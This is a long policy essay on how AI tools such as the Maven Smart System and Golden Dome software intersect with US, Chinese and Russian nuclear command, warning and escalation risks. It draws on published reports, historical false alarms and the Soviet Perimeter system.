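The Pentagon made closer integration of conventional and nuclear command an official aim in 2022. The Department of Defense's *Summary of the Joint All-Domain Command & Control (JADC2) Strategy* (2022) lists it as one of five lines of effort for what is now CJADC2. A single sentence commits the Pentagon to "collaborate and integrate with" nuclear command "where appropriate", while the other four lines, on data, people, technology and information-sharing with allies, each get at least a paragraph. A general who discussed the strategy with AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists, couldn't say much more about nuclear integration because the subject is classified.

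Elsewhere in the strategy, the Pentagon plans to use AI to speed up commanders' decisions and wants them to better predict an adversary's actions and intentions. It also expects to need "pre-approved, event-driven" authorities so that subordinates can act quickly when a foreseen event occurs. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) cite the AI plans together with the nuclear line of effort as grounds for concern. Their inclusion in the same strategy doesn't establish that AI will process nuclear information. Pre-approved authority to launch nuclear weapons would also contradict the rule that only the president can order a launch. The phrase "where appropriate" presumably excludes such authority, but what it includes isn't public.

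Officials can mean different things by integration. Lieutenant General Gebara, who recalled when the nuclear system was separate, mainly wanted more routes for messages among the several hundred nodes of NC3. Sharing a route is a fairly modest step, because an encrypted launch order can pass through the same satellite as a request for spare parts without any software analysing the two together.

A study briefing published by NDIA, a defence industry association, states that the United States lacks comprehensive means to command nuclear and non-nuclear operations together, from peacetime competition to the period after nuclear use. Commanders who did this would need to see both sets of plans, for example to keep conventional aircraft away from a nuclear strike. That requires shared data and probably shared software. Hays and Mineiro also thought integration was necessary, but wanted nuclear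 command to proceed more cautiously than conventional command because its control requirements are unusual.

It is also uncertain how much of this has happened. GAO notes that the Pentagon's past attempts to connect its systems or build unified networks often failed, so a 2022 strategy is weak evidence of what is connected today.

### Maven at NORAD, Northern Command and STRATCOM

Northern Command has been more open about Maven than the other headquarters with links to nuclear warning. In August 2024 its commander, Gen. Gregory Guillot, said it was moving to the Maven Smart System to share live data, including targeting and logistics information, with other commands, according to Aviation Week's *NORTHCOM Transitioning To Maven Data-Sharing Platform*. He also hoped the system would give a better picture of what was approaching North America.

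Much of that picture has nothing to do with nuclear missiles. For example, NORAD's aircraft intercepted long-range Russian aircraft 16 times in 2025. Forecast International's *NORAD’s Two Paths Amid Modernization* (2026) reports that NORAD is quietly upgrading its infrastructure for interfaces that combine data and alerts, similar in some ways to MSS. If those alerts came to include missile warnings, it would be very important for operators to keep checking their displays against voice reports from the sensor sites.

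Much less is public about STRATCOM's use of Maven. Palantir said the 2024 contract would first cover Central, European, Indo-Pacific and Transportation Commands, and Northern Command with NORAD. It did not list STRATCOM among these first commands. Bloomberg Government later reported that every combatant command uses Maven, but it equated a combatant command with a "regional theater". STRATCOM has no region, so it is unclear whether the report includes it. Neither STRATCOM nor the Pentagon would confirm to DefenseScoop whether STRATCOM uses Maven.

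Even a confirmed STRATCOM user account would show little about the risk to nuclear decisions, because that risk depends greatly on the user's task. The user might be planning conventional strikes, following the war with Iran, or updating the files on a Russian missile base for a nuclear plan. The public record doesn't distinguish among these tasks.

### Golden Dome

President Trump announced Golden Dome, a planned missile shield for the United States, in January 2025. The Pentagon wants it to stop ballistic missiles, hypersonic weapons, cruise missiles, aircraft and drones, whatever warheads they carry. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Industry Consortium Conducts Live C2 Demonstration for Golden Dome*, Guillot told a House hearing in March 2026 that perhaps the biggest challenge was combining "a dozen or more" command systems on one screen, where operators could follow a missile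 from launch to interception.

Nine companies are building the software that would do this. They include Palantir, Anduril and Scale, according to Potomac Officers Club, a networking group for defence contractors. The software has to connect older systems from the Missile Defense Agency and the Army, among others. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, said in March that the new network was so far "comparable" to those older systems. He aims to have a working capability by 2028. The first large tests, one of them in New Mexico in June, focused on the software and on new links between sensors and weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026). Further tests depended on fiscal 2027 funding, which was still uncertain in late August.

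Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* (2026) reports that senior officers see a key role for AI in Golden Dome. The software could also spread to US forces abroad, according to Aviation Week's *Wider Roles Eyed For Golden Dome Command And Control* (2026). Troops defending an overseas base from conventional missiles might then rely on the same program as the people defending the United States from nuclear missiles.

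Northern Command sets the operational requirements for Golden Dome. The same general also commands NORAD, which tells the US and Canadian governments whether North America is under attack. The Pentagon hasn't published Golden Dome's design, so it is unclear whether NORAD's assessment would draw on the new system. The temptation to use it would be strong, because the people assessing an attack and the people firing interceptors need much of the same information, such as where a missile came from and where it will land. But they can tolerate different mistakes, because a false track might lead the defenders to waste a few interceptors, while in a nuclear assessment it could lead a president to believe that an attack had begun.

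### How a conventional attack could look nuclear

Strategists first examined entanglement seriously in the 1980s, when they worried about war between the United States and the Soviet Union. The Atlantic Council (2021) lists Barry Posen's 1991 book *Inadvertent Escalation* among the most important works on the subject. Much of the later debate concerned what would happen if US forces threatened another country's nuclear weapons. Acton's 2018 article *Escalation through Entanglement* drew attention to the opposite case, in which China or Russia attacks something that US nuclear command depends on.

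In a conventional war, a country may attack its enemy's command or warning equipment to weaken the enemy's conventional operations. If that equipment also serves nuclear forces, the attack damages nuclear command too, whether or not the attacker wanted that. Acton calls this an "incidental attack" and expects such attacks to become more likely because China, Russia and the United States all plan to strike command systems in a conventional war and have better weapons for doing so. The consequences are also getting worse, since US nuclear command relies increasingly on shared equipment and has fewer backups after decades of cost-cutting.

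*Reducing the Risks from Nuclear Entanglement* (Acton, Li and Zhao, 2018) describes several ways this could lead to nuclear use. In one, misinterpreted warning, the victim wrongly concludes that a nuclear attack is about to follow.

US strategy includes plans to reduce the damage from a nuclear war by destroying enemy nuclear forces before launch and intercepting some of the missiles that were launched. That takes very good sensors, especially against missiles carried on trucks. If US leaders were losing those sensors, they might feel that they had to act soon, before this "damage-limitation window" closed, even if they didn't expect a nuclear attack that day.

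The third danger is crisis instability, in which a government fears losing its nuclear forces and feels pressure to disperse or use them first. Acton and colleagues thought this mainly affected China and Russia, because the United States was unlikely to worry that either could disarm it. Golden Dome could make the problem worse, because Chinese and Russian leaders already fear that US defences might intercept any missiles that survived a US first strike.

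### A warning satellite seen from both sides

Suppose that China and the United States are fighting a conventional war in the western Pacific, and China wants to hit a US air base with conventional missiles. A US infrared satellite detects each launch and alerts the base's defences, so Chinese commanders decide to disable the satellite. *Entanglement* (Acton, Arbatov and colleagues, 2017), a collection by Russian, Chinese and US specialists, reports that some Chinese experts have argued for doing this. The commanders see it as a limited action because it kills nobody and helps with a battle already under way.

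Officers in Washington have lost one of the sensors that would detect a nuclear missile heading for an American city. They know that China might disable such a sensor to help it in the regional battle, but also that it might do so before a nuclear strike, to delay the warning or get past US homeland defences.

If the officers forget the conventional motive, they could greatly overestimate the chance that China is preparing a nuclear strike, as some invented numbers show. Suppose they put that chance at 1% before the attack. They think China would attack the satellite with 90% probability if it were preparing a nuclear strike, and 30% if it only wanted to win the conventional war. After the attack, they should raise their estimate to about 3%. If they forget the conventional motive and assume that a China with no nuclear plans would attack the satellite only 1% of the time, they will raise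 it to about 48%.

This is why Acton thinks that making leaders aware of the problem would help. The numbers also show that using the same satellites for conventional and nuclear missions can both increase and reduce risk. China would have little reason to attack a purely nuclear satellite in a conventional war, but such an attack would be much more alarming than one on a shared satellite.

The conflict could escalate even if the officers get the estimate right. The United States might bomb the anti-satellite weapons responsible, perhaps deeper inside China than it had struck before. It might also threaten nuclear retaliation, as the Pentagon's 2018 nuclear policy did for attacks on nuclear command and warning systems. Chinese leaders would see US aircraft over China's interior and hear nuclear threats after what they regarded as a minor attack on a satellite. If they moved their nuclear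 missiles out of garrison for safety, US analysts would have to judge, with one satellite fewer, whether China was taking a precaution or preparing to launch.

There are good reasons to doubt that the first step would happen, or that it would lead to nuclear war. The Chinese contributors to the 2017 volume think the United States probably overestimates China's willingness to use anti-satellite weapons. The Russian contributors expect both sides to leave warning satellites alone in a conventional war, though they can't be certain. The United States would still have radars and other satellites, and every hour without incoming missiles would be evidence that a nuclear strike had not begun. No two nuclear-armed countries have fought a war of this kind, so nobody can measure the risk. A series of threats, alerts and strikes that each side considers defensive is easier to imagine than an immediate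 US launch, which seems very unlikely.

### China's missiles and warning system

China's DF-26 missile, which has a range of several thousand kilometres, reportedly comes in a single version that can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. Several other Chinese missiles have nuclear and conventional variants that look alike. Some missile bases oversee both nuclear and conventional brigades, so Acton and colleagues suspect that the two kinds of brigade share some command facilities.

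This matters when US forces use MSS to find truck-mounted launchers faster. They might destroy nuclear DF-26s, believing them to be conventional. Ploughshares' *Why the Next Shooting War Could Go Nuclear* quotes Acton as saying this would be "extremely escalatory" from China's perspective. A better image detector wouldn't solve the problem, because the warhead is out of sight. Analysts would need other evidence, such as the launcher's brigade or the number of guards.

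The problem may have become more serious since Acton described it. Andrew Erickson's (2025) summary of the Pentagon's latest report on China describes the DF-26 as a logical way to deliver a low-yield nuclear weapon. A conventional version of another missile, the DF-27, has a range of 5,000 to 8,000 kilometres. Korda (2026) explains in *The Pentagon’s (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report* that the Pentagon report is less useful on how China organises its missile units because it concentrates on new information and mostly doesn't repeat older assessments.

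China is also moving towards launching its missiles on warning of an attack. The Pentagon assesses that Chinese satellites can detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch, and that an alert reaches commanders within three or four minutes. China has loaded more than 100 silos with missiles. Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* warns that the shift to launch on warning creates more chances for escalation through false signals and misread data, as in the Cold War. The shift also means that the satellite case applies in reverse. If US forces blinded a Chinese warning satellite to help conventional weapons get through, Chinese leaders might fear that they were about to lose the silos.

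China promises never to use nuclear weapons first, and most Chinese analysts trust the promise completely. Foreign specialists are less sure that it would hold after conventional strikes on Chinese nuclear forces. Chinese strategists have traditionally paid little attention to accidental escalation, and China has had few nuclear crises to learn from. Acton and colleagues point out that leaders who think accidental escalation is improbable are more likely to assume the worst about an ambiguous event.

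### Russia's bases, radars and command centres

Russia keeps its strategic bombers at the same airfields as other aircraft, and its missile submarines at the same bases as other warships. US missiles aimed at the conventional forces could therefore also destroy nuclear forces. The bombers can carry conventional or nuclear weapons, and Russia's new Sarmat missile will reportedly be able to carry conventional gliders as well as nuclear warheads.

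Russia also commands its strategic nuclear forces and conventional operations from separate centres in the same complex, the National Defence Management Centre in Moscow. Its warning radars also track objects in space, which would help it to attack US satellites. The United States might bomb the radars to protect its satellites, according to Acton and colleagues.

Such a strike would be especially dangerous if Russia had already lost its warning satellites. According to the Russian contribution to *Entanglement*, Moscow might respond to that loss by starting the launch sequence for its long-range missiles. Under standard procedures, it would probably then wait until its radars either confirmed an attack or were destroyed. US attacks on satellites and then radars, each made for sensible conventional reasons, could therefore match the pattern Russian officers expect at the start of a nuclear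 war.

US planners might find these targets hard to avoid. NATO has few forces near the Baltic states and would need time to send more, so the United States might strike command sites deep inside Russia to slow its advance. Acton notes that stationing more troops in the region would reduce the need for such strikes, although Russia would find the troops provocative.

The war in Ukraine offers some evidence that attacks on dual-use sensors and forces do not always provoke a nuclear response. Ukrainian drones damaged a Russian missile-warning radar in May 2024 and destroyed strategic bombers at several airfields in June 2025, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. But Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Russian officers had no reason to read the attacks as the start of a Ukrainian nuclear strike. They would find it much harder to rule out a nuclear strike if US forces carried out the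 same attacks.

### Why countries share anyway

The simplest reason for using the same systems for conventional and nuclear missions is to save money. Russia mixed its forces for economic and administrative convenience, according to the Russian contributors, and separating them would be expensive. In the United States, a second set of warning satellites for conventional use would cost billions of dollars and detect the same rockets. Peczeli and Bahney (2021) also attribute Cold War co-location to various motives, which suggests that few countries became entangled through a deliberate strategy.

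The resilience argument for sharing is stronger for communications than for warning satellites. If nuclear command has two dedicated routes for a message, each with a 70% chance of surviving an attack, the chance that at least one works is 91%. Six shared routes with only a 50% chance each would raise this to about 98% if they fail independently. But if there is also a 10% chance that a software fault or cyberattack disables all six at once, the figure falls to about 89%, which is lower than with the two dedicated routes. Sharing therefore helps most when there are many routes of different kinds. If both missions depend on the same few satellites, sharing does not provide a backup.

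Some governments also hope that combining conventional and nuclear missions will protect their conventional forces. According to the Chinese contributors to *Entanglement*, China has found that US commanders may hesitate to attack a conventional missile brigade if nuclear weapons could be nearby. China did not mix its conventional and nuclear missiles for this purpose, but the added protection makes it reluctant to separate them. Its Rocket Force would also find the reorganisation difficult.

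The hesitation is real, but relying on it is risky because it prevents an attack only if the attacker knows that the target is shared and considers it not worth the danger. The pressure to attack is also greatest when the conventional war is going badly. If the attacker strikes anyway, the defender must choose between a nuclear response and backing down. Acton, writing in War on the Rocks, accepts that threatening a nuclear response would have some logic if the systems had only nuclear uses. But because they also help to fight conventional wars, an attacker has conventional military reasons to hit them and may not believe the threat.

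On balance, the case for sharing is good for communications with many independent routes and weak for launchers when an enemy can't tell the conventional ones from the nuclear ones. Warning satellites fall somewhere between, because duplicating them would be wasteful but a conventional war gives an enemy a strong reason to attack them.

### What AI adds

Almost everything in this inventory would exist without AI. The United States used its warning satellites for both conventional and nuclear missions in 1991, and the DF-26 could carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead before Palantir connected a language model to MSS.

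AI increases the risk of unintentionally striking nuclear forces mainly by speeding up conventional campaigns. Suppose that one in ten DF-26 launchers carries a nuclear warhead and US forces can't tell which. If they destroy five launchers chosen at random, they have a 41% chance of hitting at least one nuclear missile. If better detection and faster planning let them destroy 50 in the same time, the chance is over 99%. Each strike carries the same risk as before, but the faster pace gives political leaders less time to notice that the campaign has started to threaten China's nuclear forces.

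China might also react before it loses any launchers. If its leaders believe that AI can track their mobile missiles continuously, they may disperse them earlier in a crisis or launch them sooner, even if the AI is much less capable than they fear. Hersman, Younis and colleagues treat the ability to anticipate an adversary's actions as a risk factor in its own right, because a government may respond to a prediction before the other side has done anything.

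Shared software also gives an enemy something new to attack. MSS helps US forces find conventional targets, so an enemy would have an obvious reason to break into it. NORAD's headquarters uses the same platform. US investigators who found foreign code there might not know whether the intruder wanted to slow air strikes, steal intelligence or interfere with warning of a nuclear attack. Acton and colleagues saw this problem in cyber operations generally, since code that only collects information can look like code meant to cause damage.

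Planners could use the same tools to reduce some of the danger. MSS could warn a user that a launcher belongs to a brigade with nuclear weapons, or that a proposed strike would hit a radar that Russia uses for missile warning, and send the decision to a more senior commander. Somebody would have to compile that information before a war and accept that some strikes would take longer.

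## AI inside nuclear command systems

Nuclear command relied on computers long before MSS existed. In the 1950s, the SAGE air defence network used large computers to process radar data and guide fighters towards bombers. The first missile-warning radars automatically filtered cluttered returns, which operators could not have done unaided. By the 1970s, software for the warning satellites could pick out rocket plumes against the background. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) describes this software as a precursor of modern pattern recognition.

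In most of this older software, people wrote the rules. An engineer might program a computer to raise an alert if a heat source is brighter than a set level and moves like a rocket. Machine-learning models, such as Maven's image detectors, instead learn from labelled examples. When a written rule causes a false alarm, an engineer can find and change the rule, but finding and correcting the cause of an error in a learned model is much harder.

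Much of the automation in US nuclear command still seems to be of an older kind. Saltini and colleagues list software that combines sensor data to characterise a possible attack, tracks the readiness of nuclear forces, presents options to commanders, and composes an authenticated launch message once a person has decided. Whether AI is "already in" nuclear command therefore depends on what counts as AI. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) reports that participants in a February 2025 workshop agreed AI was already in use, mainly in early warning and signal processing. But their example, combining data from several command centres, used what they called classic AI, which follows programmed rules.

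The table lists the main possible uses of AI, starting with those furthest from a launch decision.

| Use | What AI would do | Public status in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Maintenance | Predict which equipment will fail | In use elsewhere in the armed forces, proposed for NC3 |
| Network defence | Detect intruders and faults | Work under way, extent unknown |
| Message routing | Choose a safe path for an order | Proposed |
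| Early warning | Separate missiles from false tracks | Rule-based software in service, machine learning in development |
| Planning and retargeting | Draft and revise strike options | Support tools in development |
| Advice to leaders | Interpret a crisis and predict an adversary's reactions | Older software presents options, newer uses proposed |
| Automated retaliation | Launch without a human decision | Ruled out |

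### Maintenance, networks and messages

Colonel Ryan Rose of the Space Force told a 2025 conference that AI could find trends in historical data and help plan maintenance and upgrades before anything broke down (TWZ, *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal*, 2025). For example, a model might detect that a submarine transmitter's power supply is behaving as others did shortly before they failed. If the model is wrong, technicians replace a good part or miss a bad one, but they can usually catch the error by inspecting the part. The workshop participants saw little risk in this use. The worst case is probably a model that wrongly clears the same part at every site, because backups that share a part can fail together.

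Network defence is the only use of AI in nuclear command on which outside experts report current work. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, give it as an example of continuing progress. The software learns the pattern of normal network traffic and flags departures from it much faster than a person could. But it might also mistake legitimate activity for an attack and cut a link that commanders need. Traffic in a nuclear crisis would be very different from ordinary traffic, and exercises only approximate it, so false alarms might be most common when they would do the most harm. A sensible compromise would let the software isolate a single workstation on its own but require a person to approve closing a command link.

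Major General Ty Neuman of Global Strike Command proposed the third use at the same conference. Neuman expects future orders to have so many possible paths, some of them compromised, that no operator could work out which is fastest and safest, so AI would choose. A bad choice could delay or lose an order but should not be able to create one, because the crews who receive a message check its codes. An enemy might still learn how the software chooses and jam some paths to force messages onto a path the enemy can block. Sending the order by several paths at once, as nuclear command already does, limits the damage.

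Neuman also insisted on a human in the loop because AI is only as good as its data. But a person who needs software to judge the paths can't really check its choice between them. For message routing, the useful human work is deciding beforehand which paths the software may use and testing what it does when some of them fail.

### Early warning

Developers have done more public work on machine learning for early warning than for any other use close to a launch decision. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the Space Force in 2024 to reduce false missile tracks. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is likely to be a missile. Agahi also suggests comparing a suspected launch with the heat signatures of known missiles, and looking for odd sensor readings that point to a broken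 instrument.

*Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) reported in September that the Pentagon was seeking AI to reduce the confusion of missile defence. The Defense Innovation Unit asked for software that combines radar, satellite imagery, video and classified reports in *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, a request for proposals that closed on 24 September. The software should display results within five seconds of receiving data, and ideally within two. Each alert should include a confidence score and its sources, and the software should support workflows with an analyst in the loop, a human on the loop, or neither. The request concerns space and missile threats in general, so it isn't evidence of a plan to automate nuclear warning. But as the previous section explained, the same satellites and radars serve both missions.

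Machine learning suits some of this work. Sensors have recorded many test flights, space launches and conventional missile attacks, and a model can learn from these to recognize a rocket. It is much harder to train a model to recognize a nuclear attack, because no country has ever attacked another with nuclear missiles. Developers have to simulate attacks, which requires assumptions about how many missiles the enemy fires, from where and in what order. A model trained only on large salvos might give a low score to a real attack that began with two missiles.

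A confidence score can also be misleading. Suppose developers train a model on equal numbers of simulated attacks and harmless events, and it later gives an alert a score of 99%. In the simulator, an alert with that score was 99 times as likely to be an attack as a harmless event. In peacetime, though, the chance that any given alert is a real attack might be one in a million before anyone looks at the score, and the score should raise it only to about one in 10,000. In a severe crisis, when officers already put the chance at 1%, the same score should raise it to about 50%. Officers therefore need to know how the developers chose the training data, and somebody still has to judge how likely an attack was apart from the score, which depends mostly on the political situation.

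Adversaries can build decoys or tamper with a model's training data. They also develop new weapons, such as gliders that manoeuvre in flight, for which there may be few recordings to train on. New US satellites cause a milder version of this problem, since a model trained on data from the old sensors may perform differently on data from the new ones.

Combining sensors with AI could also weaken the check that dual phenomenology provides. Suppose satellites produce ten false launch reports a year that pass the first tests, and radar wrongly supports one in every 1,000 such reports. The two would agree on a false attack about once a century. If the software lets the satellite report affect how it interprets a faint radar return, radar might wrongly support one false report in 20. The two would then falsely agree about once every two years. These numbers are invented, but the risk they illustrate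 is a good reason to make each sensor's result final before any program combines the results.

A filter that removes false tracks has the opposite weakness, because it may remove the track of a real missile before operators see it. The Space Force could run any new model beside the existing software for several years, with access to the raw data, and have people examine every difference between their results. This would show how the model handles ordinary events, but not how it would handle an attack.

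### What people did in 1979, 1980 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command (which then ran US bombers and land-based missiles) showed a massive Soviet attack. Data from a training exercise had entered the live warning system. Fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command aircraft, though the president was not on board. Officers contacted the radar and satellite sites, learned that none had detected any missiles, and called off the alert within minutes.

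On 3 June 1980 a faulty computer chip at NORAD inserted false numbers into messages to other headquarters. Strategic Air Command's screens showed two missiles, then many more, and bomber crews started their engines. But the numbers kept changing and didn't match those at other command posts, and the sensor sites reported no missiles. The same fault caused another false alarm three days later.

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported one missile launch from the United States and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, later recalled that the computer gave the warning its highest level of reliability. Soviet radars could not yet have detected any missiles. Petrov distrusted the new system and thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, so he reported the warning as a false alarm. Investigators eventually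 blamed sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

In the two American cases, the sensors were right and a computer between them and the commanders was wrong, so people could resolve the error by checking with the sensor sites. AI might have helped in 1980, since the changing numbers are an anomaly that software can detect. It might have made the 1979 case worse, because a model trained on simulated attacks would probably have classified the exercise data as a real attack with high confidence. Any AI system should leave in place the separate way to reach the sensor sites that was the safeguard in both years.

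Petrov had no such source and had to think about what an enemy would plausibly do. His reasoning was correct that night, but it would have failed against a deliberate attack with five missiles, and a different officer might have passed the warning on. Human checking can also fail when the computers are right. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Crew members under stress had reported that the aircraft was descending, although the ship's computers correctly showed it climbing. Hays cites the incident as a warning against valuing speed above everything else. The incident also suggests that it is best for people and software to check each other, with enough time to catch mistakes.

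### Planning and retargeting

Today's war plans take a long time to prepare. If a president wants an option that the plans don't include, STRATCOM has to work out which weapons can reach the targets, when they would arrive, and what they would destroy. General Anthony Cotton, who then led the command, said in November 2024 that he would rather ask the president for "a couple of minutes" than a couple of hours. Saltini and colleagues imagine AI that continuously produces and reprioritises strike options as new intelligence arrives.

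Some of the speed could come from ordinary software. There are more than 3.6 million ways to assign ten weapons to ten targets, one each, but standard optimisation methods can find the best assignment in a fraction of a second by following rules that anyone can check. Machine learning would matter more for the inputs, such as an estimate of where a mobile launcher will be in an hour. These inputs are also the least certain parts of the plan. The workshop participants thought AI planning would need a lot of observational data and put planning and targeting among the riskier uses.

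Faster planning software would give the president more options, which could be valuable if the alternative were a larger strike than the president wanted. It would also reduce review, because staff can spend months checking a prepared plan for bad assumptions about, say, the number of people living near a target, but could not check a plan produced two minutes ago as carefully. If STRATCOM adopts such tools, it could start by using them to draft plans in peacetime, when people have time to check the results. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) also lists operational planning among the areas where AI can improve efficiency, but warns that some of the risks are inherent in machine learning.

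### Advice to leaders

An AI adviser would affect the beliefs on which leaders base a decision. Hays describes tools that could model how a crisis might escalate, simulate an adversary's reactions and identify options that leaders had overlooked, somewhat like a war game running in near real time. Tired officials might well benefit from a program that listed waiting as an option. Some workshop participants also hoped that AI could offset human bias.

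Evidence is even scarcer here than in early warning. Leaders of nuclear-armed states have been through few crises together, and the records are incomplete. A model can produce a detailed account of how Russia's president would react to a strike with little evidence to support it. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that language models were still too brittle, skewed and opaque for intelligence analysis that supports nuclear decisions. The models have improved a great deal since then, but there is still no record of how that president behaves in a nuclear war.

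The workshop participants also worried that if AI finishes the analysis sooner, leaders may feel that they should decide sooner, particularly if they assume that the enemy has the same tools. Supporters expect the faster analysis to give leaders more time to think. The participants wanted the government to compare AI with other ways to give a president more time, such as changing the plans for prompt launch, but they knew of no official method for making that comparison.

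AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues, more reassuringly, that politicians are too confident in their own judgement to follow a machine's advice blindly. That is probably true of the final decision, but confidence offers less protection against a mistaken AI summary, which a leader may accept as fact and reason from.

### What Strategic Command has said

STRATCOM has been open about wanting AI. In October 2024 Cotton told an intelligence conference that AI "will enhance our decision-making capabilities" but that "we must never allow artificial intelligence to make those decisions for us". He said the command was developing AI-enabled decision-support tools. He also asked for research into how errors could spread from one model to another and how AI could enter nuclear decisions indirectly, as reported in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI ‘Will Enhance’ Nuclear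 Command and Control, Says STRATCOM Boss*. A month later he promised that STRATCOM would never have a "WOPR", the computer that nearly starts a nuclear war in the 1983 film *WarGames*. He said he wanted more efficient handling of surveillance products and of information about the status of his forces.

Cotton was more specific in his March 2025 statement to the Senate. He said STRATCOM would use AI and machine learning "to enable and accelerate human decision-making", and that it needed data scientists and platforms that worked at several classification levels. He saw opportunities to "bridge the gap toward adopting AI/ML into the nuclear systems architecture", which suggests most of the adoption had yet to happen. He also promised to keep a person in the loop wherever an action was "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Because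 the promise covers "informing" a decision, it would, if taken literally, require a person between the software and the president when a warning is assessed as well as when a launch order goes out.

Admiral Richard Correll, Cotton's successor, has continued this approach. At STRATCOM's 2026 Deterrence Symposium, he listed integrating AI and autonomous systems among the tasks of a "once-in-every-other-generation" modernisation, alongside new missiles, submarines and bombers and a renewed NC3, according to Salem in *STRATCOM*. The list doesn't specify which parts of nuclear command would get AI, or when.

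Outside experts disagree about how far this integration has gone. Saltini and colleagues wrote in July 2025 that the integration of cutting-edge AI was "highly likely" to be under way. They relied partly on Cotton's statements and partly on agreements between AI developers and the laboratories that design US warheads. The agreements are weak evidence, because a laboratory can use a model for research without connecting it to systems that carry warnings or orders. Two months later, Shanahan saw "no evidence that any nuclear state", including the United States, intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or formal decision procedures. That is hard to reconcile with Cotton's testimony, which Shanahan quotes in the same article, unless Shanahan meant only the most critical functions. Hays's narrower claim, that the United States had made no explicit policy decision as of January 2026 to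 put AI into the critical decision points of NC3, fits the record better.

In June 2026 Scharre and Depp judged that nuclear uses were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which was focusing on AI for conventional planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. Their judgment is credible because much nuclear equipment is too old to run modern AI and the people in charge have other worries. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a former official recalls nuclear specialists asking why they needed to discuss AI at all when weapons programmes were late and over budget.

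Secrecy makes it hard to be certain, but the U.S. nuclear command system probably contains a lot of old automation and some machine learning in peripheral roles, with more planned. The Pentagon therefore has a chance to decide where AI should not be used before contractors finish the new equipment, after which removing it would be much harder.

### China

There is much less evidence about China, and most of it is indirect. Saltini and colleagues note that China could adopt AI faster than the United States or Russia because its nuclear command system is simpler and has no Cold War hardware to work around. China is also building a warning system, described in the previous section, that alerts commanders within minutes. A country that wants to launch on warning has an obvious use for software that confirms an attack quickly. But this is an inference from China's needs, and no published Chinese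 plan confirms it.

China's conventional forces are adopting AI. The Irregular Warfare Center cites a February 2026 analysis by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute that documents the use of AI in managing warships. This shows technical ability, but it is weak evidence about AI in nuclear command. Chinese leaders have traditionally kept very tight political control there, and if they worry about officers acting without permission, they have reason to worry about software doing so too.

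At the February 2025 workshop, two China specialists joined a discussion of whether anything China did should change the American analysis. China's actions probably should change what the United States prepares for. If China used an unreliable model in its warning system, the model's mistakes would endanger the United States, which would want to avoid triggering one. Copying the model would not reduce that danger. But if American officials assumed the worst about Chinese automation, they might feel pressure to copy it anyway, and Chinese officials might make the same assumption about the United States.

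### Perimeter

No country is known to have come closer to automating nuclear retaliation than the Soviet Union. Its Perimeter system, also called Dead Hand, was designed to ensure a counterattack even if a US strike killed the leadership. According to *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), the system would monitor for a nuclear attack on Soviet territory and, if it could not reach the high command, automatically pass launch authority to the lower-level official operating it.

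More detailed accounts rely heavily on interviews with former Soviet officers. By these accounts, leaders would switch Perimeter on in a crisis, and sensors would monitor for the light, shaking and radiation of nuclear explosions. If the sensors detected these signs and the links to the General Staff had failed, officers in a deep bunker could fire rockets that would fly over the country and radio launch orders to the surviving missiles. The system entered service in the mid-1980s and used no machine learning.

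On this evidence, Perimeter still required a person to act, although it is often called a doomsday machine. That person would have been poorly placed to judge anything, in a bunker with no contact with superiors and with instruments indicating that the country was under nuclear attack. The system could also have made a hasty launch less likely, because Soviet leaders who trusted it had less reason to fire on an uncertain warning if retaliation would follow even after their deaths.

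The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter still existed and was on duty. Whether Russia has since added AI or removed the officers is not publicly known, and claims that it has done either are speculation. The design suggests a danger, because Russia's nuclear and conventional command centres share a complex in Moscow. A conventional strike there might cut the links that Perimeter checks, leaving the explosion sensors and the officers in the bunker as the remaining safeguards.

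Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have argued that the United States needs its own dead hand to deter an attack on Washington, because a surprise attack could leave a president no time to respond. But the United States has submarines at sea that would probably survive such an attack, and airborne command posts to send them orders. An automated system would add a continuing risk of mistaken launch. If that risk were 0.1% a year, it would be about 3% over 30 years. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit, calls automated retaliatory launch "highly risky" in *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* and recommends against it. It is also wary of fully autonomous nuclear weapons, since current technology has trouble identifying objects reliably and navigating without satellites. Russia is developing a nuclear-armed underwater drone, but it is unclear how autonomous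 it would be.

### Using automation to threaten

Perimeter was meant to deter a nuclear attack. Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether a government could use automation more aggressively, to make a threat that would otherwise sound like a bluff easier to believe. They surveyed members of the British parliament and the general public. In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia and threatens NATO countries such as the United Kingdom with nuclear attack if they help Estonia.

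This threat is ordinarily hard to believe. Carrying it out would invite nuclear retaliation against Russia and break a very strong norm against using nuclear weapons, so a British government might expect Russia's leaders to back down. If a computer would launch automatically, Russia's leaders would have given up that option in advance. The respondents found the automated threat more credible, and it made them more willing to back down. Schwartz and Horowitz regard such systems as extremely dangerous and present the result as a warning that governments may be tempted to build them.

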